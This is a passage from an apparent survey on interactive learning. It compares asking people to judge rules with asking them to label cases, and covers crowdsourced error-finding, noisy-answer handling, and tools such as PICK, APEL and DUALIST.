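- At first, workers submitted pages and waited minutes or hours for a trusted person to judge them, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. Attenberg and colleagues changed the system to show the classifier's answer immediately.
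- Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since these were easier to find than misses. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues split the task in two, one for misses and one for false alarms, which also let the system reject many irrelevant submissions automatically.
- A fixed bonus gave workers no reason to look for serious errors. In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents.

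For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages turned out to be errors. When people instead inspected pages sampled evenly across the classifier's confidence levels, 9% were errors. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. But finding a page takes longer than judging one, and Attenberg and colleagues don't report times, so we can't tell which method took less work.

About three quarters of the submissions did not produce a verified error. Some may have been attempts to cheat or honest disagreements about a page. Others may have been pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence, which also earned a small bonus.

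The stronger result is that the game turned up different kinds of errors than sampling did. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless, while sampling mostly found pages it was already unsure about. The errors from the game also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well, but it did poorly on the errors found by sampling. Workers had apparently found whole kinds of pages that the classifier misjudged, which is what a learner needs if it has learned the wrong concept.

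These classifiers are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence of how easily people could find errors in a current model. Later projects such as Adversarial NLI and Dynabench applied the same idea to language models by asking people to write text that a model would get wrong.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) gives people a more specific target. Its method learns readable rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, then shows a worker one rule and asks for a case where that rule leads to a mistake. This is close to Angluin's subset query, because the worker needs to think only about cases the rule covers.

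### Correcting one prediction in a small sample

The learner can also make the search easier by showing its predictions on a few cases instead of its whole rule. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, give the example of a biologist who helps a program build a family tree of animal species. The full tree is too large to check, so the program picks six species at random, say dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra, and shows how its current tree groups them. The biologist either accepts this small tree or corrects one thing in it, such as by saying that dolphins and whales belong together in a group without zebras.

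The person may choose any mistake to correct, and the guarantee holds even if they always choose the least helpful one. Suppose there are N candidate rules, including the target, and each screen shows c predictions. The learner always proposes a rule that fits all the answers so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it reaches a rule that makes a mistake on at most a share ε of screens within

2c (2 ln(N/δ)/ε + 1)

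screens. For 1,024 candidates, five predictions per screen, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,000 screens. That is far more than the ten counterexamples that the halving method needs, but the person never has to check more than five predictions at a time, and can accept a correct screen with one click. It is also a worst-case limit, so the learner may need far fewer.

The learner can keep each rule for a fixed number of screens instead of updating it after every one. It then proposes at most about 4c different rules, or 20 here, although the maximum number of screens roughly doubles. Keeping a rule for longer also provides enough answers to check whether it is good enough for learning to stop.

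Dasgupta and Luby point out that people naturally correct the biggest mistake, which can be the least useful choice. Suppose a filter scores ten messages for suspiciousness, from 0.1 to 1.0, and the person wants it to flag all ten. It starts by flagging none, and after each correction it lowers its threshold only as far as it must. If the person first corrects the most glaring miss, the message at 1.0, the threshold drops only to 1.0 and the filter still misses the other nine. Working down from the top this way takes ten corrections, while correcting the message at 0.1 first fixes all ten at once.

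An interface could ask for the mildest mistake that the person is sure about. Milder mistakes would be borderline cases, which people label inconsistently.

A false "yes" can still eliminate the target rule, because the learner treats every prediction on an accepted screen as correct. People are less likely to overlook a mistake among five predictions than in a whole rule, but a random sample can still miss rare errors. With five independently chosen pictures per screen, a rule that is wrong on 2% of pictures would pass, because it would make a mistake on fewer than 10% of screens.

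### Pointing to an error of a given kind

People can search for one kind of thing much faster than they can label everything they see. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) studies class-conditional queries, which take advantage of this. The learner shows about a hundred small pictures and asks the person to point to a house, or to say that there isn't one.

The learner can use such questions to find errors in a proposed rule. It takes a sample of pictures, shows only those that the rule does *not* label "house", and asks for a house. It then does the same for every other label. To test the rule "sunny", it would ask two questions:

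- Here are the pictures that the rule rejects. Does any of them show a tank?
- Here are the pictures that the rule accepts. Is there one without a tank?

Any picture the person points to is a counterexample. If the person truthfully answers "none" to both questions, the rule is right about the whole sample. The questions cover both accepted and rejected cases, so if the sample includes a case that a too-narrow rule misses, the error can't go undetected as it did in Wason's task.

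If the target rule is among the candidates and every answer is correct, the learner can use these counterexamples to run the halving method, which takes far fewer questions than it would need random labels. The savings are much smaller if no candidate agrees with all the person's answers. Let η be the error rate of the best candidate, and let d measure the complexity of the class of rules. To find a rule with an error rate of at most η + ε, the learner needs about dη²/ε² questions or dη/ε² random labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, the number of questions is about one-fiftieth of the number of random labels it would otherwise need.

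Even the best rule may be wrong about a few odd pictures. If so, a person who searches a large sample for mistakes will point to one of them, and the learner would wrongly discard the best rule. Balcan and Hanneke's method avoids this by using many small samples. If the best rule is wrong about 1% of pictures, each sample contains six pictures, so at most one in 16 samples is likely to include an exception. The learner discards a rule only if it is wrong about the pictures that people point to in more than a ninth of the samples.

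All this assumes that an answer of "none" is correct. The students in the photo-search study overlooked a small, blurry bicycle in a single photograph, so someone who scans a hundred thumbnails will probably miss some counterexamples.

### Finding a case that every remaining rule gets wrong

A counterexample to one rule may teach the learner very little. If the proposed rule is a brightness threshold of 0.5, a person might report a mistake at 0.51, which moves the threshold only slightly. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a SEARCH query, which asks for a case that every remaining candidate rule gets wrong.

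Suppose the remaining candidates are all brightness thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. They disagree about a picture at 0.5, so an ordinary label can help choose among them. But they all reject a picture at 0.2, so a tank at that brightness would prove every rule in the version space wrong, which no label on a picture between 0.3 and 0.7 could do.

The learner needs somewhere to go after this, so Beygelzimer and colleagues give it a series of increasingly complex classes of rules. Their basic method works as follows:

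1. Start with the simplest class, which may contain only the rule "always no".
2. Ask the person for a case that every remaining rule gets wrong.
3. If there is one, move to the simplest class containing a rule that fits all the answers so far. Then ask for labels on cases where the remaining rules disagree.
4. If there is none, stop if the error is already small enough. Otherwise, halve the allowed error and ask for more labels.

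If the k-th class after the simplest one contains the target rule, the method needs roughly k + log₂(1/ε) searches, in addition to labels, to reach an error rate of at most ε. For k = 3 and ε = 1%, that is about ten searches.

A single search can save many labels when the target is rare. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only within a range that covers a thousandth of a scale. A learner that can only ask for labels may need about a thousand of them to find the range. But if a person supplies one value inside it, the learner can find each end by repeated halving. Fourteen labels are enough to locate each end to within a ten-thousandth of the scale.

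The person doesn't have to understand all the remaining rules. The learner can pick out the cases in a database on which all these rules agree, and the person can then look for mistakes among those cases with any tools they like. For example, an editor could search the pages that a hate-speech filter let through. Beygelzimer and colleagues see this as an advantage over class-conditional queries, which limit the person to a fixed set. A set of a hundred pictures may not include a penguin, for instance, but a web search will find one.

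Searching usually takes more effort than labeling, so one version of the method accounts for the difference. If a search takes as much effort as 50 labels, the learner requests up to 50 labels before each search. The total effort is then at most about twice what the necessary labels and searches would take.

The guarantee requires the person to be right about the cases they find. This is fairly safe to assume, because people can choose a clear example, whereas a learner that asks for labels may pick a confusing one. Assuming that no counterexample exists whenever the person fails to find one is much less safe. Someone who starts searching a million photographs for a tank under a cloudy sky and gives up after ten minutes hasn't shown that none exists, but the learner would still keep its brightness rule.

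## Handling wrong answers and a missing correct rule

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the learner uses it. For example, someone might give up looking for a cloudy tank and wrongly report that there isn't one. If the learner is comparing two heads by their accuracy on 220 random labels, one wrong label shifts each score by less than half a percentage point. But if the learner deletes every rule that an answer contradicts, one mistake can delete the target rule, and later answers can't restore it.

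A wrong label is as harmful as a wrong answer about a rule if the learner uses the label to delete rules. Questions about rules are riskier mainly because the learner asks few of them and uses each answer to remove many candidate rules.

### Requiring two contrary answers

Suppose a person answers five questions, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that every question bears on the target rule, so any wrong answer contradicts it. If one contrary answer eliminates a rule, the target survives only if all five answers are right, which has probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it takes two, the target also survives a single mistake, and the probability rises to

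0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.92

Requiring two contrary answers to remove a rule also keeps wrong rules longer. Suppose each answer has a 1/2 chance of contradicting a particular wrong rule. After n questions, that rule remains with probability 1/2ⁿ if one contrary answer removes it, and (n + 1)/2ⁿ if two are needed. After five questions, the probabilities are 3% and 19%. The learner needs about three more questions to get back to roughly 3%, which gives the person more chances to make a mistake. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the correct rule survives those eight questions with probability 0.81, still much better than the 0.59 for five questions when one contrary answer is enough.

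Allowing for a wrong answer adds proportionally fewer questions when there are many candidates. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find one of a million objects if one answer may be wrong. Without mistakes, 20 are enough. With at most one mistake in n questions, each object is compatible with n + 1 different series of answers, so a million times n + 1 can't exceed 2ⁿ, the number of possible series. This requires at least 25 questions, and 25 are enough.

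However, a fixed threshold works badly in long sessions. If two contrary answers eliminate a rule and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the correct rule has only a 39% chance of remaining after 20 answers.

### Lowering a rule's probability instead of deleting it

The learner can avoid fixed thresholds by updating each rule's probability, as APEL does for database queries. If people answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, it multiplies a rule's probability by p when the rule agrees with the answer and by 1 − p when it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At 90% accuracy, each answer that contradicts a rule makes that rule nine times less likely relative to rules that agree with the answer.

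The four patterns for 24-hour times show how a rule can recover from a wrong answer. Pattern C, the correct one, requires two digits for the hour. Suppose the person first accepts 9:30 by mistake and then answers everything correctly.

| Case | Answer | Patterns it contradicts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 9:30 | yes (wrong) | C, D | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
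| 25:70 | no | D | 47% | 47% | 5% | 1% |
| 09:30 | yes | A | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% |
| 14:30 | yes | B | 32% | 32% | 32% | 4% |
| 7:15 | no | A, B | 8% | 8% | 75% | 8% |

A learner that deleted rules would in effect treat every answer as correct. It would have lost C after the first answer and had no rules left after the fourth.

The learner has to estimate how accurate people are. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed 70%, and their students chose the right option 72% of the time. The researchers then estimated an error rate for each student and each subject area without using the answer key, treating students as more reliable if they tended to agree with the other students and with the language model. These estimates predicted which answers were right only slightly better than assuming 72% for everyone (a mean squared error of 0.185 against 0.20).

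### Why a clear question can beat an even split

The number of bits a learner gains from a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates evenly is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A perfect answer provides 1 bit of information. An answer with 90% accuracy provides about 0.53 bits, and one with 65% accuracy provides only 0.07. Experts who chose between two reward functions by reading them were right 65% of the time, so about eight of their answers would provide as much information as one answer with 90% accuracy.

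If the split is uneven, the learner gains the entropy of the answer minus H(p). A clear question can therefore be worth more than a confusing one that splits the candidates better:

| How the question splits the candidates | Accuracy | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 90% | 0.53 |
| Three to one | 90% | 0.41 |
| One against fifteen | 90% | 0.14 |
| Evenly | 65% | 0.07 |

Even a question that singles out one candidate rule in sixteen gives twice as much information as a question that splits the candidates in half but is hard for people to judge.

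*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 meters per second. A learner that ignores human error might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because this splits the range in half, but these speeds are too close for anyone to tell apart. If people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal speed, a question about 2 and 8 also splits the range at 5 and is much easier to answer.

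Their method scores a question by how uncertain the learner is about the answer, minus how uncertain the person would be. Two identical options score zero. The older method they compared it with tries to remove as many hypotheses as possible, so it treats two identical options as a perfect question, since the learner can't predict which one the person will pick.

In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people tried two simulated tasks and 12 tried a real robot. People found the new method's questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The method can stop by itself when no remaining question would give enough information to justify asking it. But it relies on a model of which questions people find hard, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model would limit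 the method.

### PICK's threshold and the dates problem

At first, PICK removed a candidate after one vote against it, and large shares of participants in these early trials eliminated every candidate. When Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to two votes, noticeably fewer participants did so. They report an average of 27%, with a range of 4% to 52%, but don't make clear whether this is the size of the drop or the share of participants who still eliminated every candidate. The comparison was also uncontrolled, because they ran these trials on ten people at a time and revised other parts of the study along the way. Still, the arithmetic above predicts an improvement.

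Sometimes a learner can't get two contrary votes. The patterns "any number of a's, including none" and "one or more a's" differ only on the empty string, so no second case can separate them. PICK then lowers the threshold to the number of cases available. In this example, a single answer decides between the patterns, so it would make sense to ask the person to confirm it.

In the dates problem, where the right rule was missing, 13 of the 50 people who only read the patterns (26%) correctly rejected them all, 5 were unsure, and 32 picked a wrong one. The most popular choice, picked by 19 people, looks carefully written because it sets different day limits for different months, but the limits are swapped, so it accepts April 31 and rejects January 31. Someone shown the date 04/31/2026 can reject it just by knowing the calendar. Among people who judged examples, 66% to 70% correctly eliminated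 every pattern.

This result may overstate how well PICK works, because any tool that makes it easy to eliminate every candidate will do well when none of them is correct. In the access-control study, where the right policy was always available, people who judged examples were also more likely than readers to end up with no policy.

An empty list is therefore only moderate evidence that the right rule was missing. Suppose it is missing 12% of the time, as it was for Zhong and colleagues' database queries. Suppose also that people eliminate everything 68% of the time when it is missing and 15% of the time when it isn't. The chance that an empty list means a missing rule is then

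(0.12 × 0.68) / (0.12 × 0.68 + 0.88 × 0.15) = 0.38

With these numbers, mistakes would cause most of the empty lists.

### Corrections as steps toward the target

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) extends the halving method to handle corrections that are sometimes wrong. Its theory covers rankings and groupings as well as yes-or-no rules.

In one framework, every possible model is a node in a graph, and two nodes are connected if a person could correct one model into the other. The only condition on the graph is that every right correction must lie on a shortest path from the proposed model to the target.

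For example, a rule for three photographs is a list of three labels, so the graph of the eight possible rules is a cube. Suppose the learner proposes "yes, yes, no" and the target is "no, yes, yes", which is two steps away. The person, who doesn't have to know about the graph, may correct either the first or the third label, and either correction leaves one step to go.

For a ranking of restaurants, a correction might swap two neighbors in the list, and the distance is then the number of pairs in the wrong order. But if the person may point to any two misplaced restaurants, however far apart they are in the list, no suitable graph exists.

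The method works as follows:

1. Give every candidate the same weight.
2. Propose the model with the smallest total distance to all the candidates, counting each in proportion to its weight.
3. When the person responds, multiply the weight of every model that fits the response by p and the weight of every other model by 1 − p.
4. Mark any model that reaches half of the total weight as a finalist, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.
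5. Propose each finalist many times, and accept one if at least half of the responses confirm it.

Step 2 chooses the proposal with the smallest total distance, so no correction can fit more than half of the total weight. If one did, moving the proposal one step in that direction would bring it closer to more than half of the weight and reduce the total distance.

In each round, the total weight therefore falls by at least half on average. The target's weight typically falls by a factor of only 2^H(p), because most responses fit it. The target's share of the total thus grows by about 1 − H(p) bits per round, the same quantity as in the section on even splits. Since its share starts at 1/N, it takes about log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) rounds to become large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the full method finds the target, and the expected number of proposals is at most

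(1 − δ) log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) + o(log N) + O(log²(1/δ))

The second term grows more slowly than log N, and the third depends on the chance of failure the learner allows. For 1,024 candidates and a small δ, the first term is about 19 if answers are 90% accurate and 152 if they are 65% accurate, compared with 10 if every answer is right.

The other terms can matter a lot in practice. With δ = 0.05, even a single finalist requires 15 confirmation questions at 90% accuracy and 103 at 65%, which few people would put up with.

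The bound also relies on several assumptions:

- The target is among the starting candidates.
- Each response is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2 and known to the learner. Wrong responses may be deliberately misleading.
- The learner can propose models that are not candidates themselves.

Dropping the last assumption can make the bound much larger. Suppose the candidates divide points on a flat chart with a straight line, and the learner may propose only such lines. Each correction is then guaranteed to contradict only at least a quarter of the weight. For 1,024 candidates at 90% accuracy, the first term of the bound rises from 19 to about 220, and below about 88% accuracy the bound no longer applies.

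The assumption of equal accuracy is the least realistic. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe point out that people might very often approve a wrong model because they never looked at the case it gets wrong. If someone approves wrong rules 60% of the time, a learner that repeatedly asks them to confirm a wrong finalist will most likely accept it.

### When repeating a question helps

If errors are independent, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. This works for slips, such as clicking the wrong button. But Angluin and colleagues distinguish slips from persistent errors, where a person gives the same wrong answer every time. Three identical answers provide no more information than one in that case, but a learner that treats them as independent will lower the odds of the right rule by a factor of 729 relative to a rule that fits the wrong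 answers.

Asking about similar cases may not help either. Someone who mistakenly thinks the leading zero is optional will accept both 9:30 and 7:15, and these two votes are enough for PICK to drop the right pattern. It would be better to ask in a different form, such as "Must hours before 10 start with a zero?", or to ask someone else.

Majority votes also fail when a question has many right answers. Suppose the learner puts animal photographs in one group and asks how to split it. The person might separate birds from mammals the first time and pets from wild animals the second. Both corrections could be right, so differing answers don't mean the person made a mistake. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's method can use both, because each correction raises the share of every grouping consistent with it.

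People who don't know the answer should be able to say so. A forced guess between "yes" and "no" provides no information, and it misleads a learner that assumes 90% accuracy. Angluin and colleagues studied learners that accept "I don't know" for some cases. In one version, the final rule may classify those cases either way, because if a person can't decide whether a blurry digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the rule classifies it.

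### When the answers contradict each other

A learner can give a rule a high probability even when every candidate is wrong, because the candidates' probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose only two candidates remain, and both are wrong. One contradicts four of ten answers and the other contradicts six. If the learner assumes that answers are 90% accurate, the first is 9², or 81, times as likely as the second, so the learner gives it a probability of 99%. Yet someone who is right 90% of the time would make four or more mistakes in ten answers only about 1% of the time.

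One solution is to include "something else" as a candidate and assume that it predicts each answer no better than a coin toss. If this candidate starts with a probability of 12% and the two wrong rules start at 44% each, it ends at 83% after those ten answers. The learner can use that high probability as a signal to look for more rules.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies a related idea to robots. In one example, a robot is learning how close to the table a person wants it to carry a coffee mug. The person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, a goal the robot's hypotheses don't cover. With a standard method, the robot draws false conclusions about the table, and its behavior swings back and forth. With the new method, the robot detects that none of its hypotheses explains the push well, so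 it learns much less from the push. This reduces the error, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. An earlier version, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), notes that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it.

Before looking for new rules, the learner should show the person the conflicting answers side by side, since correcting a slip is much easier than finding a new rule.

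### When no rule is left

Prasad and colleagues list three reasons why someone might eliminate every candidate. The person may have misjudged a case, the language model may not have produced the right rule, or the person may not have been clear about what they wanted. A misjudged case calls for a review of past answers. A missing rule calls for new candidates, perhaps from a different model or a reworded request. A person who wasn't clear about what they wanted has to decide, and a pair of similar cases that they judged differently is a good place to start.

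Old answers remain useful when the learner considers new candidates, since a judgment that 04/31/2026 is not a valid date stays true under any rule. When someone revises a request, PICK keeps these judgments, sends them to the language model, and then tests each new candidate against them. Prasad and colleagues found this very valuable because starting over could be very frustrating. Zhong and colleagues propose that when an improved model assigns better starting probabilities to the candidates, the learner can reinterpret all the old answers without asking anyone again.

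Old answers can still contain mistakes. If someone has judged eight cases with 90% accuracy, and all eight are relevant to the new candidates, the right new rule will contradict at least one old answer 57% of the time and at least two 19% of the time. A learner that accepts only rules matching every old answer would therefore reject the right rule more often than not.

The opposite problem is that a language model may write a rule to fit the old answers, for example by listing those cases as exceptions. Agreement with those answers is then weak evidence that the rule is right, so the learner should also test it on a few new cases.

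### What "none of these" should mean

Making people choose one of several rules keeps them from approving everything out of habit, but when the correct rule is missing, it hides this unless they can answer "none of these". The learner needs to treat that answer as evidence against all the options on offer, unlike "unsure", which gives no reason to change the candidates. The best follow-up is to ask what the person wanted instead, since their reply gives the learner a case that any new candidate must get right.

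Sometimes no rule is correct because the data can't answer the question. One request in Zhong and colleagues' data was "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", but the database recorded only each orchestra's founding date and recording company. The expert's query returned the company of the oldest orchestra, which looks reasonable but is wrong. APEL had no option for the correct response, which was that the data doesn't contain the answer. The researchers learned of the problem because someone described it in a comment box.

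### When agreement comes too easily

A session without contradictions can also be a bad sign, because the person may be approving everything without looking. Prasad and colleagues call this "meaningless confirmation" and compare it to the way people dismiss security and medical alerts. Very fast answers and long runs of "yes" are warning signs.

The learner can test whether someone tends to approve wrong rules by including a few proposals that are certainly wrong. Someone who approves wrong rules 60% of the time would approve three in a row only 22% of the time. Showing both cases that a rule accepts and cases that it rejects also helps, because a person who always says "yes" will then contradict every rule. PICK can keep showing both kinds after only one candidate is left, for people who want more assurance.

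The candidates may also all share a mistake, such as putting the month before the day. No case will then distinguish them on that point, and the person's answers may never reveal it. The learner can get candidates from another source or ask the person for an example of their own, such as a date late in the month.

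## Choosing between questions about rules and labels for cases

A learner that can ask about either rules or cases has to decide which is the better use of a person's time. The most direct comparison comes from a tutoring project. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for experts to improve a codebook, a set of written rules for labeling text. Having the experts label disputed cases and explain each label worked best.

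### Three ways to improve a codebook

The project studied what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. Two education experts wrote a codebook of rules for recognizing 29 tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or giving the answer. There were 30 possible labels, including "none of these". Over six months, the experts labeled 4,032 tutor utterances and revised the codebook as they went.

For the experiment, He and colleagues returned to the first version of the codebook. Six language models from different companies used it to label 6,595 other utterances. The researchers scored the disagreement on each utterance as

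D = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ 6

where p(c) is the share of models that chose label c. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all choose different labels.

The two experts then gave three kinds of feedback, based on the utterances that the models disagreed about:

- *Editing rules.* A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed changes to the codebook. The experts accepted, rejected or rewrote each change.
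- *Answering questions about rules.* The model wrote six questions about each label, such as what must be present for it to apply and where a similar label takes over. The experts answered in their own words, without seeing the transcripts.
- *Labeling with reasons.* The experts read disputed utterances in context, chose a label for each and wrote down why. They did not see the models' labels.

GPT-5.6 Sol used either the answers or the labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. The six models then applied each codebook to the 4,032 utterances that the experts had labeled.

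| Codebook | Agreement with the experts' labels | Time per expert | Mental effort (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | | |
| Rewritten by the model alone | 53.1% | none | |
| Experts edited proposed rules | 52.0% or 53.7% | 53 minutes | 5 |
| Experts answered questions | 55.2% to 60.5% | 179 minutes | 7 |
| Experts labeled cases with reasons | 64.9% | 169 minutes | 3.5 |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours | |

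Editing has two scores because the experts reviewed the rules for only 12 labels. For the other labels, the lower-scoring codebook kept the original rules and the higher-scoring one used the model's rewritten rules. The higher score is only 0.6 percentage points above the score the model achieved alone, so the experts' edits added very little.

The largest gains were on the ten labels that the models disagreed about most. On those ten, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.30 to 0.57 with labels and reasons and to 0.53 with the best version of the questions. The experts' own revision reached 0.43.

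Each expert answered 36 questions at about five minutes each, or labeled 60 cases at just under three minutes each. Still, both experts gave the questions 7 out of 7 for how much they liked them and for how well they expected the resulting codebook to work. They also gave them top marks for revealing distinctions they had not considered. Questions about rules may therefore help people work out what they want, even if the answers are not the best material for writing the rules.

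### What the codebook scores can't separate

The labels came with reasons, and the researchers instructed the model to take new rules only from those reasons. They did not test labels alone. An expert who explains a label is also stating part of a rule, so the result supports asking people about rules while they have a case in front of them more than it supports plain labels.

The experts who answered questions had to remember or imagine suitable cases. Showing two or three disputed utterances next to each question might have narrowed the gap, but He and colleagues didn't try this.

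The number of rules that the model could rewrite also mattered. In three of the four versions of the question method, it could change the rules for only 12 labels, and the best of these versions scored 58.0%. In the fourth, it could change the rules for 25 labels, and the score was 60.5%. The fairest comparison is between this version and labeling with reasons, which led to changes for 24 labels and scored 64.9%.

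The order of the tasks may have favored labeling. Both experts edited rules first, answered questions second and labeled cases last, with one or two weeks in between. One said that the quality of their responses changed as they worked.

The experts had also spent six months learning the material before they gave any of this feedback, so the results don't show that three hours of labeling can replace six months of work. Their own codebook may have been at a disadvantage in the test. They never changed a label once they had agreed on it, so some of the test labels may reflect older versions of the rules. With only two experts on one project, the differences could also partly reflect how these two people work.

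The weak result for editing is easier to believe because it fits other evidence that people are poor at judging rules by reading them. The model had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts wanted, so its proposals were guesses, and a well-written guess is easy to accept. But editing also took less than a third of the time, and one expert spent only 26 minutes on it, so more careful editing might have helped.

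### Labeling a word instead of a document

An older experiment gave the opposite result. *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) compared two ways to teach a program to divide apartment advertisements into fields such as rent, utilities and contact details. A person could either label every word in an advertisement or say which field a particular word usually indicates. For example, "call" usually indicates contact details.

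An answer about "call" is a small piece of a rule, and it can affect hundreds of cases. The learner applies it to every unlabeled advertisement that contains the word, adjusting its model until it predicts "contact" for most of those occurrences.

The learner should ask about words that are both common and confusing. Druck and colleagues got their best results on the advertisements by scoring each word as

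log(number of occurrences) × average uncertainty where it occurs

The logarithm is a compromise between adding up the uncertainty over all occurrences, which would favor very common words, and using the average alone, which would favor very rare ones.

The researchers watched people work for ten minutes and found that it took them about 4 seconds to label a word as an indicator, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label each word in a document. At that rate, an advertisement of 115 words takes about 80 seconds, as long as 20 questions about single words. They then used these times to simulate ten minutes of work on two tasks:

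| Task | Best result from labeling documents | Result from labeling words |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment advertisements, 11 fields | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| References in research papers, 13 fields | 83.2% | 88.1% |

A program that knew the correct labels gave the answers in the simulation. The learners also used different training methods for the two kinds of answer, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference. Only three people tried both methods, for ten minutes each, but all three trained a more accurate model by labeling words.

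The accuracy figures are of historical interest, since a current language model could probably sort these advertisements from a short instruction. The times are still relevant because people don't read or click much faster than they did in 2009.

*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) combines both kinds of question in a tool called DUALIST, which asks about words and whole documents. The release announcement, *DUALIST* (Settles, 2011), reports that users often reached 90% of the best known accuracy within a few minutes, mostly on standard tests of text classification. This suggests the combination is efficient but doesn't show how much each kind of question contributed.

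### Judging proposed labeling rules

A person can also judge a whole labeling rule, such as "if a review contains the word *refund*, mark it as negative". Boecking and colleagues (2021) introduced a method in which the system proposes such rules and a person gives feedback on them. According to *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system learns from the feedback which rules are effective and uses this to choose which rules to propose next.

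Asking a person about a rule can help when there are too few labeled cases to show how accurate the rule is. This can happen in the method from *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024), where a person labels one document and the learner then looks for rules that would give that document the same label and also cover many unlabeled ones. Such a rule may apply to thousands of unlabeled documents but only a few labeled ones. If it applies to three labeled documents and is right only 60% of the time, it will still get all three correct 22% of the time. Someone who knows the subject may see at once that the rule is unreliable.

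Asking people to judge rules is therefore most useful at the beginning, when there are few labels. Once there are a few hundred labels, the learner can use them to measure the accuracy of common rules without asking people.

People who label data for a living may want to both write rules and label single cases. Li and colleagues interviewed five people about existing labeling tools. One liked that rules save time but complained about repeatedly having to inspect samples and write code. Another, a software engineer, considered it essential to be able to check and correct individual labels. The researchers' tool lets people define rules by filling in a form, then shows them cases on which the rules disagree or the model is unsure. Li and colleagues report that their tool matched or beat the accuracy of a case-by-case tool and a rule-writing tool in much less time. But it also gave people help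 from a language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining rules with cases.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

People may describe a rule badly even when they know what they want. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared two ways of specifying how to arrange objects in a box. People could state the arrangement directly in a formal language, or place objects and let a program infer the specification. The demonstrations captured what people wanted better than the specifications they stated directly.

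Rules that people wrote in plain English also often left out conditions that their arrangements consistently followed. Several people wrote that objects should be "clustering" around a corner, but some of them always placed the objects against the walls, while others only placed them nearby. A learner that offered "cluster the objects around the corner" as a candidate rule would get a "yes" from both groups. Showing an object near the corner but not touching the walls would distinguish the two groups.

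### Why PICK and Socrates don't conflict

Two experiments from earlier sections seem to disagree about whether it is better to ask people about cases or rules. Prasad and colleagues found that judging examples in PICK worked better than reading the rules, but Barnaby and colleagues found that choosing a described behavior in Socrates worked better than supplying an output.

The apparent conflict goes away once we look at what people had to do:

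| Question | Work for the person | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these patterns is right? | Read four formulas and imagine strings that separate them | 40% of problems |
| Should the pattern accept 9:30? | Compare one short string with a description | 70% of problems |
| Who should stay unblurred in this situation? | Compare a few possible results | 88.5% of answers |
| What is the right output for this input? | Work out the whole output and enter it | 64.1% of answers |

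The top two rows come from PICK's study of text patterns and the bottom two from the study of Socrates. The percentages are comparable only within each study, because a person had to make several judgments to solve one problem in PICK, while the figures for Socrates are for single answers.

In both studies, people did better when they only had to recognize the right result in one specific situation. Socrates describes one imaginary photograph and asks what should happen to it, rather than asking for an opinion on a general rule. This is close to asking for a label. The other method also asked for labels, but each was an entire table or a full set of objects in a photograph.

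In the other experiments too, the effort a question takes seems to depend more on how much a person has to read, imagine and write than on whether the question is about a rule or a case. A question about the word "call" concerns a rule, but it takes four seconds to answer because the rule is a single word. Labeling an advertisement takes 80 seconds because the advertisement is long. In the tutoring project, choosing a label for one utterance and explaining it took less effort than writing a general rule from memory.

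No experiment has compared PICK's yes-or-no judgments with Socrates's multiple-choice questions on the same task. A rough way to compare them is to ask how much information each gives per minute. Suppose a multiple-choice question has k equally likely answers, a person picks the right one with probability p, and mistakes are spread evenly over the rest. The learner then gains

log₂ k − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1)

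bits, where H(p) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. With four answers and 88.5% accuracy, this comes to 1.30 bits, and people took an average of 48 seconds. A yes-or-no judgment with 90% accuracy gives 0.53 bits. It is therefore the faster way to gain information if it takes less than about 20 seconds.

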